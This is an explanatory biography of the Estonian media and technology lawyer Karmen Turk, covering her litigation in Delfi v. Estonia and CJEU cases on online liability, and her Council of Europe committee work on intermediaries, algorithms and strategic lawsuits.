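# Karmen Turk: Estonian technology and media lawyer

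## Who is Karmen Turk, and what has her career consisted of?

Karmen Turk is an Estonian litigation lawyer who works on media, technology and intellectual property disputes. She is a partner at TRINITI, a law firm operating in the three Baltic states, and has taught information technology law at the University of Tartu. Her best-known case is *Delfi v. Estonia*, in which she represented a news portal before the European Court of Human Rights in a dispute over readers' comments.

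In AI law, Turk co-wrote the 2017 report behind Estonia's debate on a general law for AI and liability, and she later served as an external expert to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. A talk she gave in Tartu in March 2019 shows the kind of problem that drew her in. Her slides, *Isejuhtivad sõidukid & kindlustus* ("Self-driving vehicles and insurance"; Turk, 2019), list things that complicate the question of who is liable when a self-driving car does damage: a cyberattack, a user who failed to update the system, a system that fell short of security standards, a system that met them, and the choices of its programmers. They also list the possible consequences for whoever is responsible, from paying compensation to a fine or prison.

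### Training and practice

Most details of her career come from her firm's profile, TRINITI's *Karmen Turk*, and from speaker biographies such as *Karmen Turk*, which the European Centre for Press and Media Freedom published for an October 2022 conference in Strasbourg. People usually write or approve such texts themselves, so they are good evidence for posts and dates but weaker evidence for how much a piece of work mattered.

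Turk graduated from the Faculty of Law at the University of Tartu in 2004. She later took a *magister iuris*, a master's degree in law, from Tartu and the University of Helsinki. TRINITI doesn't give the year or make clear whether this was one joint degree or two.

The first job on the firm's list is as a lawyer at Estonian Public Broadcasting, the national radio and television broadcaster, from 2006 to 2008. In 2009 she joined the law firm Tamme & Otsmann and became a member of the Estonian Bar Association. The profile lists her as an attorney at TRINITI, then called Tamme Otsmann Ruus Vabamets, from 2010. Two of those four surnames were also in her previous firm's name, so she probably stayed with the same practice while it grew and changed its name.

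By the time of the 2019 talk she was signing herself as a partner and *vandeadvokaat* (sworn advocate), the Estonian title for a full member of the bar. She was still a partner in March 2026, when TRINITI announced that the legal directory Chambers Europe had recognised her for intellectual property in that year's edition. She leads the firm's General Advice team and belongs to the bar association's committee on intellectual property and information technology. She has also sat on expert committees of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which nearly all European states belong.

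### Clients

Her clients are largely media companies. TRINITI names three for whom she has handled numerous disputes over what an outlet or its journalists published: Postimees Grupp, which publishes the daily *Postimees*; Ekspress Grupp, which owns Delfi; and Äripäev, which publishes the business daily of the same name. Together they account for a good part of the Estonian press, and some compete with one another.

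The legal directory Legal 500 calls Turk key to her firm's media and telecoms disputes, while her colleagues handle more of the large data protection projects. It lists Postimees Grupp and Äripäev as the team's key clients. Some of the work for Postimees concerns copyright. Sometimes the company holds the licence to sell and distribute content, and sometimes another party claims to own content that Postimees has used. Chambers, another directory, adds domain names and data protection to Turk's list of subjects. She was also on the team that defended Viasat, a satellite television company, when an Estonian authors' organisation argued that such companies need authors' consent or must pay them.

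By TRINITI's own count, Turk has handled more than 300 human rights, technology and media disputes, including cases at the European Court of Human Rights and the Court of Justice of the European Union. The firm gives no breakdown, so the figure could include anything from a dispute that ended with a threatening letter to a full hearing before the Grand Chamber. It is best taken as a sign of a busy practice.

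Turk's arguments in court serve her clients and may not reflect her own opinions. A newspaper's lawyer argues that the newspaper should not have to pay, whether or not she believes it. Turk's articles are a better guide to her own views.

### Teaching and doctoral study

Turk began teaching while practising law. In 2013 she gave a guest course on open culture at the University of Tartu's computer science institute, using Wikipedia as the example. From 2014 she taught intellectual property in the information society and human rights and the internet in the university's master's programme in information technology law, which is designed for lawyers who want to work in information technology and cyber security. In 2014 she was also a visiting lecturer in "Human Rights and Technology" at the law institute of Tallinn University of Technology (now TalTech), and judged the final of an Estonian moot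 court, a competition in which students argue an invented case.

It is unclear whether she still teaches at the University of Tartu. Her firm says she is a visiting lecturer there, and ECPMF said the same in 2022. But the staff list on the university's *School of Law* page did not include her in September 2026, although it named several other visiting lecturers. Such a list might omit someone who teaches only one course a year, so her absence is only weak evidence that she has stopped.

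The evidence from Tallinn is even weaker. The course in TalTech's current catalogue most like her old one is *Human Rights, Ethics and Technology*, which Kari Käsper taught in the autumns of 2018 and 2019 and Archil Chochia has taught every autumn since. It may not have developed from her course.

Her doctorate appears to be unfinished. TRINITI's website calls her a PhD candidate in law at Tartu, researching new technologies and the liabilities of the various parties involved in them, and the 2022 biography lists her degree as *mag. iur.* Much of the TRINITI profile describes the years around 2014, so it may be out of date, and she could have defended a thesis since. But the firm would have good reason to advertise a partner's new doctorate.

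Her published articles cover topics close to that of the thesis. In 2012 she and Janno Lahe, now a professor of law at Tartu, wrote in the *European Review of Private Law* about the liability of websites that run comment sections. In 2014 she wrote alone in the Estonian law journal *Juridica* about the advantages and drawbacks of different ways of identifying people online. In 2019 she and Maarja Pild, a colleague at TRINITI, wrote in *Juridica* about robots and AI in civil law.

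### Free speech and Article 10

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression. The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and has more members. A person or company that believes a state has broken the treaty can apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, normally after trying the national courts.

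The article's first paragraph covers the freedom to receive information as well as to pass it on, so readers have a stake in it along with writers. Its second paragraph allows states to restrict expression on certain conditions, and the Court goes through these in order:

- Did the state interfere with someone's expression?
- If it did, was there a legal basis for the interference, clear enough that people could foresee the consequences of what they published?
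- Did the interference serve one of the aims that the article lists, such as protecting the reputation or rights of others?
- Was it "necessary in a democratic society"? The Court takes this to mean that the interference met a pressing social need and was proportionate to it.

Media cases often depend on the last question. The competing right usually comes from Article 8 of the same Convention, which protects private life and, as the Court has interpreted it, reputation.

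Article 10 restrains states, but it can also apply to libel suits, which are typically between two private parties, such as a businessman and a newspaper. If a court orders the newspaper to pay, that order is itself an interference with expression by the state. If the newspaper then takes the case to the court in Strasbourg, its opponent is the country whose courts ruled against it. This is why the case is called *Delfi v. Estonia*, although the dispute began with a complaint from a private party.

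### Publishers, hosts and the hosting exemption

The law treats a newspaper as a publisher because its staff read, edit and choose what it prints. It is therefore legally responsible for what appears, including a defamatory letter from a reader. A company that rents out server space stores whatever its customers upload, often without looking at it, so the law treats it as a host.

Intermediary liability is the legal responsibility of a website, host or platform for what its users publish or do. The hard cases involve services that fall between a newspaper and a server company, and a news portal with a comment section is particularly hard to classify. The portal is plainly the publisher of its articles. Strangers write the comments, which appear immediately and may number in the thousands each day, but the portal invites them, sets the rules for them and earns advertising money from the visitors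 they attract.

Suppose an anonymous reader posts a defamatory comment at 9 a.m., the victim complains at noon, and the site deletes the comment by 1 p.m. If the site is a host that didn't know about the comment before noon, it has met its legal duty and owes no damages. If it is a publisher, it has been liable since 9 a.m., and the prompt deletion can at most reduce the damages.

There are decent arguments for and against holding a site liable for its users' comments. The victim may be unable to find an anonymous commenter, which leaves the site as the only party worth suing. The site also profits from the comments and, unlike the victim, can install filters or hire moderators. But a site that risks paying for every unlawful comment has a reason to delete lawful ones too, since nobody sues it for removing too much. It is also badly placed to judge whether an accusation is true. A large company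 can afford to check everything in advance, while a small one may close its comments instead.

The European Union's Directive on electronic commerce, adopted in 2000, includes a hosting exemption for services that store information supplied by their users. A host is not liable for this information if it has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal and, where someone claims damages, is also unaware of facts that would make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the content, it must act quickly to remove it or block access. The directive also forbids states to impose on hosts a general duty to monitor what they store. Courts can still order a host to end or prevent a particular infringement, even when it owes no compensation. Estonia wrote these rules into its Information Society Services Act, and the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 later adopted them largely unchanged.

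The text leaves open who counts as a host. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg has limited the exemption to neutral services, so a service loses it by playing an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the material. Lawyers disagree about how much a news portal must do to its comment section before its role becomes active. Lahe and Turk addressed this question in a 2012 article, whose title calls the exemption a "privilege of limited liability". It is also known as a "safe harbour". Some lawyers doubt whether the arrangement serves its purpose, and Sanmark's 2021 Helsinki master's thesis, *The Intermediary Liability Conundrum*, examines whether safe harbours are useful.

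The exemption and Article 10 belong to different legal systems, each with its own top court. The Strasbourg court generally leaves it to national courts to decide whether a website qualifies as a host under national and EU law. It then decides whether the outcome, such as an award of damages against the website, is compatible with free expression. A website that is denied the exemption at home might therefore still win in Strasbourg.

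### The word *kratt*

In Estonian folklore, a kratt is a servant that a farmer builds from hay or old household tools. To bring it to life, he must make a bargain with the devil, in many versions for three drops of blood. The kratt then fetches and steals goods for him. It needs constant work and may turn on him if left idle, so in some tales he gives it an impossible job, such as making a ladder out of bread.

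Estonians now use the word "kratt" for practical applications of AI. It probably caught on with lawyers because a kratt acts on its own but serves a master, which raises the question of whether the master must compensate a neighbour whose grain it takes. "Kratt law" became the popular name for a general law on AI and liability that Estonians debated from 2017 but never passed.

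## What has she argued in court about speech and liability online?

Turk's best-known argument in court is that a news portal should not be liable for a reader's comment if it deletes the comment as soon as someone complains. She argued this for Delfi in 2014, and Delfi lost. In two later cases at the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), she represented the complaining side. One client wanted a website to delete comments about it, and the other wanted to hold an internet provider responsible for its customers' actions.

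### The article about the ice road

In winter, drivers can reach some Estonian islands by ice road, a public road across the frozen sea. On 24 January 2006 Delfi reported that a ferry company had broken the ice where such roads were due to open. The company had moved its ferries to a new route, so islanders had to wait several more weeks for the ice roads, which were faster and cheaper than the ferry. The article drew 185 comments in two days. About twenty threatened or insulted the company's main or only shareholder, whom the courts call L.

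All twenty comments appear in the European Court of Human Rights' *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015), and they vary a good deal. In one, the commenter called L. a Jew and told him to burn in his own ship. Other commenters called for a lynching or told him to drown himself. But one comment was just the word "rascal", in Russian, and in another the commenter promised to hit somebody with a cake.

Delfi was then receiving about 10,000 comments a day, mostly under pseudonyms. The comments went online automatically. A filter deleted any that contained the stems of certain obscene words, and readers could click a button to report a comment as *leim*, an insulting or hateful message. Victims could also write to Delfi directly. Under the site's rules, authors were responsible for their own comments.

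L.'s lawyers wrote to Delfi on 9 March 2006, demanding that it remove the twenty comments and pay 500,000 kroons, about €32,000. Delfi deleted the comments the same day, after they had been online for six weeks. It refused to pay, and L. sued.

The Harju County Court dismissed L.'s claim in June 2007. It ruled that Delfi's role in running the comment section was mechanical and passive, so the hosting exemption applied. The Tallinn Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the case back. In June 2008 the County Court, following the appeal court's instructions, held that Delfi was the publisher of the comments. It awarded L. 5,000 kroons (€320), a hundredth of what he had asked for.

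Delfi's appeals failed, the last in the Estonian Supreme Court on 10 June 2009. The judges reasoned that Delfi invited comments and earned more from advertising when it received more of them. Delfi also controlled the comment section, because it set the rules and could delete comments, while commenters could not delete their own. The judges therefore considered Delfi and the commenters all to be publishers, and L. could choose whom to sue. They held that Delfi should have prevented the clearly unlawful comments from appearing, and had then failed to remove them on its own initiative. They did not make clear whether prompt removal alone would have been enough, which became important in Strasbourg.

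### From the Chamber to the Grand Chamber

Delfi applied to the European Court of Human Rights in December 2009, and the case went first to a Chamber of seven judges. *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2013) lists only Villu Otsmann as Delfi's lawyer, so Turk may not have worked on the case at this stage.

Delfi told the Chamber that it merely stored the comments. It added that holding its own precautions against it would punish careful hosts and reward those that did nothing. On 10 October 2013 the Chamber held unanimously that Estonia had not violated Article 10. The judges found that Delfi could have foreseen an angry reaction to the article and that its word filter was fairly easy to get around. Delfi had also chosen to accept comments from unregistered users, whom L. would have struggled to identify. The Chamber considered the interference less severe because the Estonian courts had let Delfi choose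 its own precautions.

Delfi asked for and got a rehearing by the Grand Chamber, the European Court of Human Rights' 17-judge panel for its most important cases. Turk's involvement is clear from this point. She and Otsmann both addressed the judges at a public hearing on 9 July 2014. The court summarised Delfi's case without separating her arguments from Otsmann's.

Delfi's lawyers argued that the company was an intermediary covered by the hosting exemption, since it had removed the comments on the day it learned of them. They said it could not have known from any law or earlier judgment that it would count as the publisher of comments it had never seen. Even tort law, they argued, did not treat postal workers, libraries or bookshops as publishers.

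They also warned that if Delfi were liable for comments nobody had reported, it could either hire many moderators, who would delete anything sensitive just in case, or close its comment sections. Either way, ordinary readers would lose a place to speak. They argued that victims already had adequate remedies, because victims could get a comment removed and sue its author. An Estonian procedure for gathering evidence before trial would help identify the author.

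Delfi had told the Chamber that holding it liable served no legitimate aim, because the commenters were the ones at fault. It dropped this argument after 2013. Before the Grand Chamber, it accepted that Estonia had a legitimate aim and concentrated on whether the law was foreseeable and the interference necessary. The concession was probably sensible, since the Chamber had rejected the argument in a few lines, but it is unclear whose idea it was.

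Free-speech groups and internet industry associations made written submissions, most of them close to Delfi's position. The organisation Article 19, for example, argued that a news site should count as the publisher of its articles but only as the host of the comments beneath them.

The Estonian government replied that Delfi still allowed anonymous comments and that the monthly total had risen from 190,000 in 2009 to 300,000 in 2013. This was good evidence against the prediction that Delfi would have to close its comment sections, but weaker evidence that lawful comments were safe from removal. Delfi was deleting 20,000 to 30,000 comments a month, and the government did not show how many of those were unlawful. To read every comment, Delfi's five moderators would each have had to review about 2,000 a day, seven days a week.

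### Why Delfi lost

On 16 June 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Delfi by fifteen votes to two. As it usually does, it left the Estonian courts to decide whether the hosting exemption applied. It asked only whether Delfi could have foreseen its liability, and found that it could, because Delfi was a professional publisher and could have taken legal advice. In 2005, after a newspaper complained publicly about abuse on sites such as Delfi, the justice minister had also pointed out that victims could sue the company.

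The rest of the judgment relied heavily on the nature of the comments. The judges held that most of the twenty were hate speech or incitement to violence, which Article 10 does not protect, and that anyone could see this without legal analysis. Delfi ran a large commercial portal and had substantial control over its comment section. Its filter had missed open threats, which then stayed online for six weeks. L. might also have been unable to trace the commenters, since the pre-trial procedure had led Estonian claimants to a particular computer only in some cases. Finally, €320 was a small sum for a company of Delfi's size.

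The judges accepted that removing comments on notice could work well in many cases. But they held that a state may require a large news portal to delete hate speech and direct threats without delay, even if nobody has complained. They reasoned that a company like Delfi can monitor its own pages more easily than a potential victim can monitor the whole internet.

The majority reached this result by assuming that, under Estonian law, Delfi would not have been liable if it had deleted the comments promptly after they appeared. Four judges who voted with the majority wrote separately that this assumption was decisive. If Delfi had been liable just for letting the comments appear, it would have had to check every comment in advance, and the outcome might have been different. The four judges would have asked whether a portal knew, or ought to have known, about clearly unlawful comments. In their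 view, failing to notice such comments for six weeks came close to wilful ignorance.

András Sajó and Nona Tsotsoria dissented. They agreed that free speech does not protect racism or real threats, but they thought a duty to delete unreported comments "without delay" was little different from a duty to check them in advance. They argued that a portal could meet this duty only by monitoring its comments around the clock, and that a portal that feared liability would delete too much. They called this collateral censorship, a term they took from the American law professor Jack Balkin. It occurs when the state makes one private party liable for what another says, and the liable party then censors that speech.

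The dissenters also doubted that Delfi could have foreseen its liability, because Estonian courts at three levels had applied three different theories. They complained that nobody had examined whether Delfi's filter was reasonable for 2006 or identified which of the twenty comments were hate speech.

They have the stronger argument about monitoring. A portal cannot promptly delete a comment that nobody has reported unless a person or a program has looked at it. But Delfi displayed the number of comments on each article, so its editors could easily have seen which articles were attracting the most, and a quick look at the comments on this one would have turned up the threats. Leaving them up for six weeks is hard to excuse under almost any standard of care.

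### Turk's articles and the later law

Lahe and Turk's article on comment sections came out in 2012, between the Estonian Supreme Court's ruling and the Chamber's. It is about whether the hosting exemption covers the operators of such sections, a question the Strasbourg judges later left to the national courts. Turk wrote as an insider, since she was already practising at the firm now called TRINITI, whose name then included Otsmann's, and Delfi's application was pending.

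In 2014, the year of the hearing, she also published an article on identifying people online. This was an issue in the case, as the two sides disagreed about whether L. could have found the commenters. In its judgment, the Grand Chamber distinguished several degrees of anonymity, from users who give no details to those who log in with a national identity card.

The Strasbourg court has since been more lenient about comments that are merely vulgar. In *MTE and Index.hu v. Hungary* (2016), it ruled that Hungary had violated Article 10 when its courts held a news portal and an industry association liable for crude comments that were not hate speech. But in *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the Grand Chamber accepted the conviction of a politician who had failed to delete other people's anti-Muslim comments from his Facebook wall, so liability for hateful comments is not limited to commercial news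 portals.

The EU's Digital Services Act left the hosting exemption largely unchanged, but it also requires hosts to provide an easy way to report illegal content. Under the Act, a host does not lose the exemption merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content in good faith. This partly addresses Delfi's complaint that careful hosts are punished. The Act does not settle whether a portal that solicits comments on its own articles is a host.

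### Where a company can sue over online defamation

In the CJEU case *Bolagsupplysningen and Ilsjan* (2017), Turk and three other lawyers represented an Estonian company, Bolagsupplysningen, and its employee Ingrid Ilsjan. By their account, a Swedish trade association called Svensk Handel had put the company on an online blacklist and accused it of fraud. The association refused to delete about 1,000 comments on its forum, some of which called for violence against the company and its staff. The company wanted a correction, the removal of the comments and €56,634.99, and Ilsjan also wanted compensation.

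They sued in Estonia, where the courts first had to decide whether they could hear the case. Under EU rules, a claimant normally sues in the defendant's home country, in this case Sweden. The claimant can also sue where the harm occurred, but that place is hard to identify when people all over Europe can read the page. In 2011 the CJEU had ruled that a person could sue for all the damage in the courts of the country where they have their "centre of interests", which is usually where they live.

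The Harju County Court refused to hear the case. It reasoned that any harm had probably occurred in Sweden, because the texts were in Swedish, which most people in Estonia cannot read, and the company had given its turnover in Swedish kronor. The Estonian Supreme Court sent Ilsjan's claim back for a new decision. It then asked the CJEU whether companies could also rely on the 2011 rule, and how to determine a company's centre of interests.

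The CJEU ruled that a company may seek correction, removal and all its damages in the country where it does the main part of its business, according to IPPT's summary, *CJEU on jurisdiction regarding online publications* (2017). The location of its registered office is not conclusive. The commentary *CJEU on the place of the damage under Article 7(2)* treats it as especially significant that the same rule covers financial and non-financial harm.

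According to the legal database Interlex, however, a claimant cannot ask the courts of every country where people can read the page to order its correction or removal. A court that orders a website to change its text changes it for readers everywhere, so only a court that can deal with the whole dispute should have that power.

The ruling was more useful to companies in general than to Bolagsupplysningen, which had complained that the blacklist was paralysing its business in Sweden. If the company did most of its business there, its centre of interests was also in Sweden, and the ruling gave it no right to bring the whole claim in Estonia.

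### Trade marks and rented internet addresses

Turk addressed the hosting exemption again in the CJEU's *SNB-REACT v Deepak Mehta* (2018), this time arguing against applying it. She and Maarja Pild represented SNB-REACT, an Amsterdam body that acts for trade mark owners. It had sued Mehta in Estonia over websites selling counterfeit versions of ten members' goods. The sites used IP addresses belonging to Mehta, who owned 38,000 such addresses. He replied that he had only rented them to two companies and had not registered the sites or used the trade marks himself.

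The Harju County Court dismissed the claim. It held that SNB-REACT could not sue in its own name over its members' trade marks, and that Mehta was not liable for what the people running the sites had done. SNB-REACT appealed, arguing that the law protects only neutral intermediaries, and that Mehta had played an active part in the infringements and knew about them, having heard of them several times. The Tallinn Court of Appeal referred both issues to the CJEU.

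The CJEU ruled on 7 August 2018 that a country must allow a body like SNB-REACT to sue in its own name if national law regards it as having a direct interest in defending the trade marks and permits it to bring such cases. It also ruled that the EU's exemptions for internet intermediaries can cover someone who rents out IP addresses, even if the service lets customers remain anonymous. But the provider's role must be technical, automatic and passive, with no knowledge of or control over what customers transmit or store, and the provider must not help them improve their online sales. The CJEU left it to the Tallinn court to decide whether Mehta met these conditions.

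TRINITI describes the case as one about "bad faith" internet services, but this was its client's accusation and the CJEU made no such finding. In March 2019 the firm announced an international award for an intellectual property case of the year, which was very probably this case.

Turk had now argued on both sides of the exemption. For Delfi, she argued that a business that invited and profited from comments was a mere intermediary, and for SNB-REACT, that the courts should reject Mehta's claim to be one. The two positions are compatible, because Delfi deleted the comments on the day it learned of them, while Mehta, according to SNB-REACT, had received repeated warnings. Her arguments therefore don't show whether she believed in removal on notice herself or was only representing her clients.

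### Disputes in the Estonian courts

After Delfi lost its case in Estonia, the Tallinn Court of Appeal ruled in 2012 and 2013 that a newspaper publisher and a news portal were liable for readers' comments, but it awarded no compensation for the insults in either case. The European Court of Human Rights cited these outcomes in 2015 as a sign that the burden on portals was modest.

Other disputes concern what journalists themselves report, where the hosting exemption does not apply. In June 2020 TRINITI announced that an appeal court had also rejected a "star chiropractor's" claim against the television journalist Katrin Lust. The announcement appears on Turk's profile, but among general news about the firm, so it is unclear whether she worked on the case. There is better evidence that she worked on a dispute between the business daily *Äripäev* and the politician Eerik-Niiles Kross. TRINITI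 lists it among her notable cases and says she acted for the newspaper. The firm calls the dispute precedent-setting but does not explain what the precedent was or say who won.

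## What has she done as an expert for governments and European bodies?

Most of Turk's advisory work has been for the Council of Europe. She sat on at least four of its expert committees on internet and media law between 2014 and 2023, as vice-chair of one and chair of another. She also advised the European Commission's expert group on AI, trained judges abroad and worked on Estonian bills.

These committees usually have 13 members, some chosen by member states and the rest independent experts. They mainly draft recommendations, which the Committee of Ministers, representing the member states' governments, then adopts. A recommendation isn't binding, but the European Court of Human Rights sometimes cites one when it interprets the Convention. Committee members write these texts together, so the texts are poor evidence of Turk's own views.

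### Internet freedom

Turk's first committee, MSI-INT, met from March 2014 to September 2015, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee of experts on cross-border flow of Internet traffic (MSI-INT)*. Its task was to write standards to keep lawful content moving freely across borders. Oliver Schenk, a German government lawyer, chaired the committee, and Turk was an ordinary member.

The Council of Europe's *Report of the working meeting of the MSI-INT* (2014) describes how Turk, Schenk, Gabrielle Guillemin of the organisation Article 19 and the committee's secretariat agreed on a proposal for a recommendation on internet freedom at a United Nations internet conference in Istanbul that September. They built on earlier work by Michael Kogler, an Austrian official.

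They proposed that each state measure itself against a list of indicators. One is that the state keeps the internet running even during political unrest. Another is that laws on online speech are clear enough for people to tell whether they are breaking them. The committee supported the approach but worried about how to get governments to do a proper review. The final text, CM/Rec(2016)5, did not solve this problem. It asks states to assess themselves periodically and to produce national reports "where appropriate" (Council of Europe, 2016), so a government with something to hide can easily avoid publishing one.

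The committee's other recommendation, CM/Rec(2015)6, was already awaiting approval as a draft in October 2014. It asks states not to restrict internet traffic within their territory in ways that needlessly disrupt the flow of information across borders.

### Internet intermediaries

Turk was vice-chair of MSI-NET, a Council of Europe expert committee on internet intermediaries that worked through 2016 and 2017. She served under Wolfgang Schulz, a law professor in Hamburg. The committee had to draft a recommendation on intermediaries and prepare a study of algorithms and human rights, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee of experts on Internet Intermediaries (MSI-NET)* (2015). The Council's *Meeting report* (2017) records that the members unanimously re-elected Turk and Schulz in March 2017.

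The Council of Europe's *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018) names MSI-NET as its author and Turk as the committee's vice-chair. Her firm, TRINITI, calls her a co-chair, as did Turk herself in *AI… in our interest for our benefit in our name*, her slides for a 2019 lawyers' conference in Edinburgh. The slides credit the study to "MSI-INT", which was probably a slip because they give the committee's full name correctly.

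She was not the lead drafter of either text. Matthias Kettemann, a researcher in Frankfurt, drafted the recommendation, and Benjamin Wagner, then at a research institute in Berlin, drafted the study.

The Committee of Ministers adopted the recommendation on 7 March 2018. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2018) asks states, among other things:

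- not to put pressure on intermediaries outside the law;
- to get an order from a court or another independent authority before demanding that an intermediary restrict content, except in urgent cases or where the content is illegal in any context, such as child abuse images;
- to follow the same principles as the EU's hosting exemption and its ban on general monitoring duties;
- to avoid deadlines so short that hosts delete lawful content to be safe.

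States should also make sure that companies publish clear rules, tell users when they remove content, and offer a way to complain. Companies that select or edit content may have greater duties, depending on their role.

Much of this resembles what Delfi argued in Strasbourg. The preamble even states that traditional media may act as intermediaries when they give users space to publish. The hosting exemption had been EU law since 2000, so these similarities don't show that Turk influenced the text. Thirty people, including officials from several governments, attended the March 2017 meeting, where all the members and participants agreed that the limits on liability needed reaffirming.

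### What the algorithms study found

The study is about software that makes decisions about people or prepares those decisions for a human. According to the study, the difference between the two often matters little in practice. If a program recommends deleting a post and the moderator has no time to think about it, the moderator only approves the recommendation. Nobody can then give the user proper reasons for the decision, which makes it hard to challenge.

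The paper goes through the rights in the Convention one by one. On fair trials, it warns about police forces that use their own records to predict crime. If those records reflect prejudice, the predictions will too, and officers may trust them more because they come from a computer. The paper also argues that it was too early for software to replace judges, partly because a program that predicted court decisions was right only 79% of the time. That figure comes from a 2016 experiment and is weak evidence about today's systems. The paper's other concern, that overworked judges might leave decisions to software meant only to assist them, has held up better.

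On privacy, the study explains that a company can combine two harmless facts about someone with a large dataset to infer a third that the person never disclosed. On elections, it cites an experiment in which Facebook told users which of their friends had voted. The researchers estimated that this single message led to about 340,000 extra votes.

The section on free expression is closest to Turk's own practice. It discusses a unit at Europol, the EU's police agency, that assessed 11,000 messages with violent extremist content in its first year. Platforms reportedly removed 91.4% of the material. Because the unit dealt with posts that broke a platform's own rules as well as illegal ones, the section objects that a public authority could get lawful speech removed without going to court. It also warns that algorithms could not recognise irony. Language models have since become much better at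 this, which weakens the warning, but the objection about courts still stands.

At one point the study overstates the case law. It cites the 2016 judgment in favour of the Hungarian portal Index.hu as evidence that the Strasbourg court considers any duty to filter or remove certain types of comments an excessive burden. But a year earlier, in *Delfi*, a case Turk had lost, the Grand Chamber had accepted a duty to remove hate speech and threats without waiting for a complaint.

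The study also covers who should be liable for harm that an algorithm causes. The law usually holds liable whoever could have prevented the harm. But a programmer may not know how a customer will use the software, and the customer may not understand how it works. The study leaves open whether product liability should cover software.

They were equally cautious about new laws, writing that there was "far too little information" for well-founded decisions. As a first step, they preferred greater transparency and accountability to direct regulation. For transparency, they thought it more helpful to disclose what an algorithm is meant to achieve, which variables it uses and what data it was trained on than to publish its source code, which few people could use.

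In their nine conclusions, they demanded more of governments. They wrote that public bodies should take responsibility for decisions they base on algorithms, and should assess an algorithm's effects on human rights before using it. They also called for certification and audits, and repeated the ban on general monitoring.

According to TU Delft's *Council of Europe Recommendations on Human Rights Impacts of Algorithmic Systems* (2020), a later committee, MSI-AUT, followed up the study and drafted a recommendation on algorithmic systems, which the Council of Europe published in April 2020. Schulz was the committee's vice-chair. Turk doesn't seem to have been a member, since the Council of Europe's alphabetical list of members goes directly from Schulz to Karen Yeung.

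By 2020 Turk had joined a fourth committee, on free expression and digital technologies. The Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Freedom of Expression and Digital Technologies (MSI-DIG)* (2020) lists her among the seven representatives of member states. The seven also included an Amsterdam professor and an independent consultant, so the listing doesn't mean that she worked for the Estonian government.

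### Lawsuits meant to silence critics

Turk's most senior post was chair of MSI-SLP, the committee on strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs). People bring these suits to silence or wear down critics, often targeting defendants like Turk's media clients, so she knew the problem from the defendants' side. The intermediaries recommendation had already included a request that states consider laws against SLAPPs.

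The committee's members elected Turk chair at their first meeting in April 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Strategic Lawsuits against Public Participation held its first meeting* (2022). They later re-elected her unanimously, with no other candidate. She was still chair at the fourth meeting in October 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2023). Council of Europe minutes list Flutura Kusari and Tarlach McGonagle as the drafters, so Turk's job was probably more to steer the discussion than to write the text.

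The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the result on 5 April 2024. *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)2 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2024) defines SLAPPs to include threats to sue as well as actual lawsuits, and lists ten warning signs. Suppose a property developer sues a reporter personally, rather than her newspaper, in a court far from her home and for more money than she will ever earn. The case would show at least three of these signs: targeting an individual, choosing a court that makes her defence harder and demanding an excessive remedy. A case need not show all ten to be a SLAPP, but the more it shows, the more likely it is to be one.

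Under the recommendation, states should let courts dismiss such cases early. The defendant would first show that the claim arises from their participation in public debate and that several warning signs are present. If the court accepts the application, the claimant must provide evidence against dismissal. Courts should also be able to make the claimant put up money for costs in advance and, if the case proves to be a SLAPP, pay all the defendant's legal costs. Other recommended measures include limits on damages, a public register of SLAPPs, and legal, financial and psychological support for the people targeted.

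A rich, aggressive claimant may still have a good case, so the recommendation stresses access to the courts and gives both sides a hearing before an early dismissal. It suggests that judges might require a claim to be both abusive and unlikely to succeed before dismissing it, which protects people with good cases. But a wealthy claimant with an arguable case could still put a journalist through a full trial, and the journalist would have to pay for the defence until the court ruled on costs.

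A coalition of groups campaigning against SLAPPs welcomed the text as comprehensive and said it could greatly limit the damage if states actually implemented it (ECPMF, 2024). The praise was not entirely independent, because Kusari was also a legal adviser at ECPMF.

### The Commission's AI guidelines

TRINITI calls Turk an "external member" of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), while she calls herself an "external expert" in her Edinburgh slides. Neither source explains what the role involved. She was not one of the group's 52 appointed members. She may have commented on drafts or given advice on request, but there is no good evidence of how much she contributed. Her slides describe the group as responsible for drafting the AI ethics guidelines, which could be misread as a description of her own role.

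The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group derived seven requirements from these, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability, and added a checklist for developers. The guidelines are voluntary. They largely do not address the law, so they would not help a court decide who should pay when an AI system causes damage.

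### Training judges and drafting bills

In 2014 Turk worked on a joint EU and Council of Europe programme in Ukraine. According to TRINITI, she and two other specialists helped develop a course on the internet and human rights for the country's national school for judges. In 2016 she was an expert for a wider programme that trained judges and prosecutors in Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine to apply the rule of law online. TRINITI also lists her as coordinator of a group on free expression and online media within the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

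According to the profile, she helped prepare Estonian bills for a Tourism Act and a Copyright and Related Rights Act. The profile doesn't include dates, who asked her to help, or which provisions she worked on. Estonia's copyright law is still the Copyright Act of 1992, so the second bill was probably the Justice Ministry's rewrite from the early 2010s, which never passed.

### Her own writing on rights and technology

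A textbook chapter she wrote with Maarja Pild and the cyber law researcher Anna-Maria Osula is a better guide to her views than the committee texts, though it too has several authors. In *Tehnoloogia ja inimõigused* ("Technology and human rights"), they argue that governments must protect people from companies and criminals as well as from the state, but must not use fighting crime as an excuse for mass surveillance.

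They also place heavy duties on technology companies, because people now exercise many of their rights through them. The United Nations principles they cite distinguish between a state's duty to protect human rights and a company's responsibility to respect them. The chapter goes further and says technology companies must respect, protect and fulfil human rights. It does not explain how a company would do this, or what should happen when one user's rights conflict with another's.

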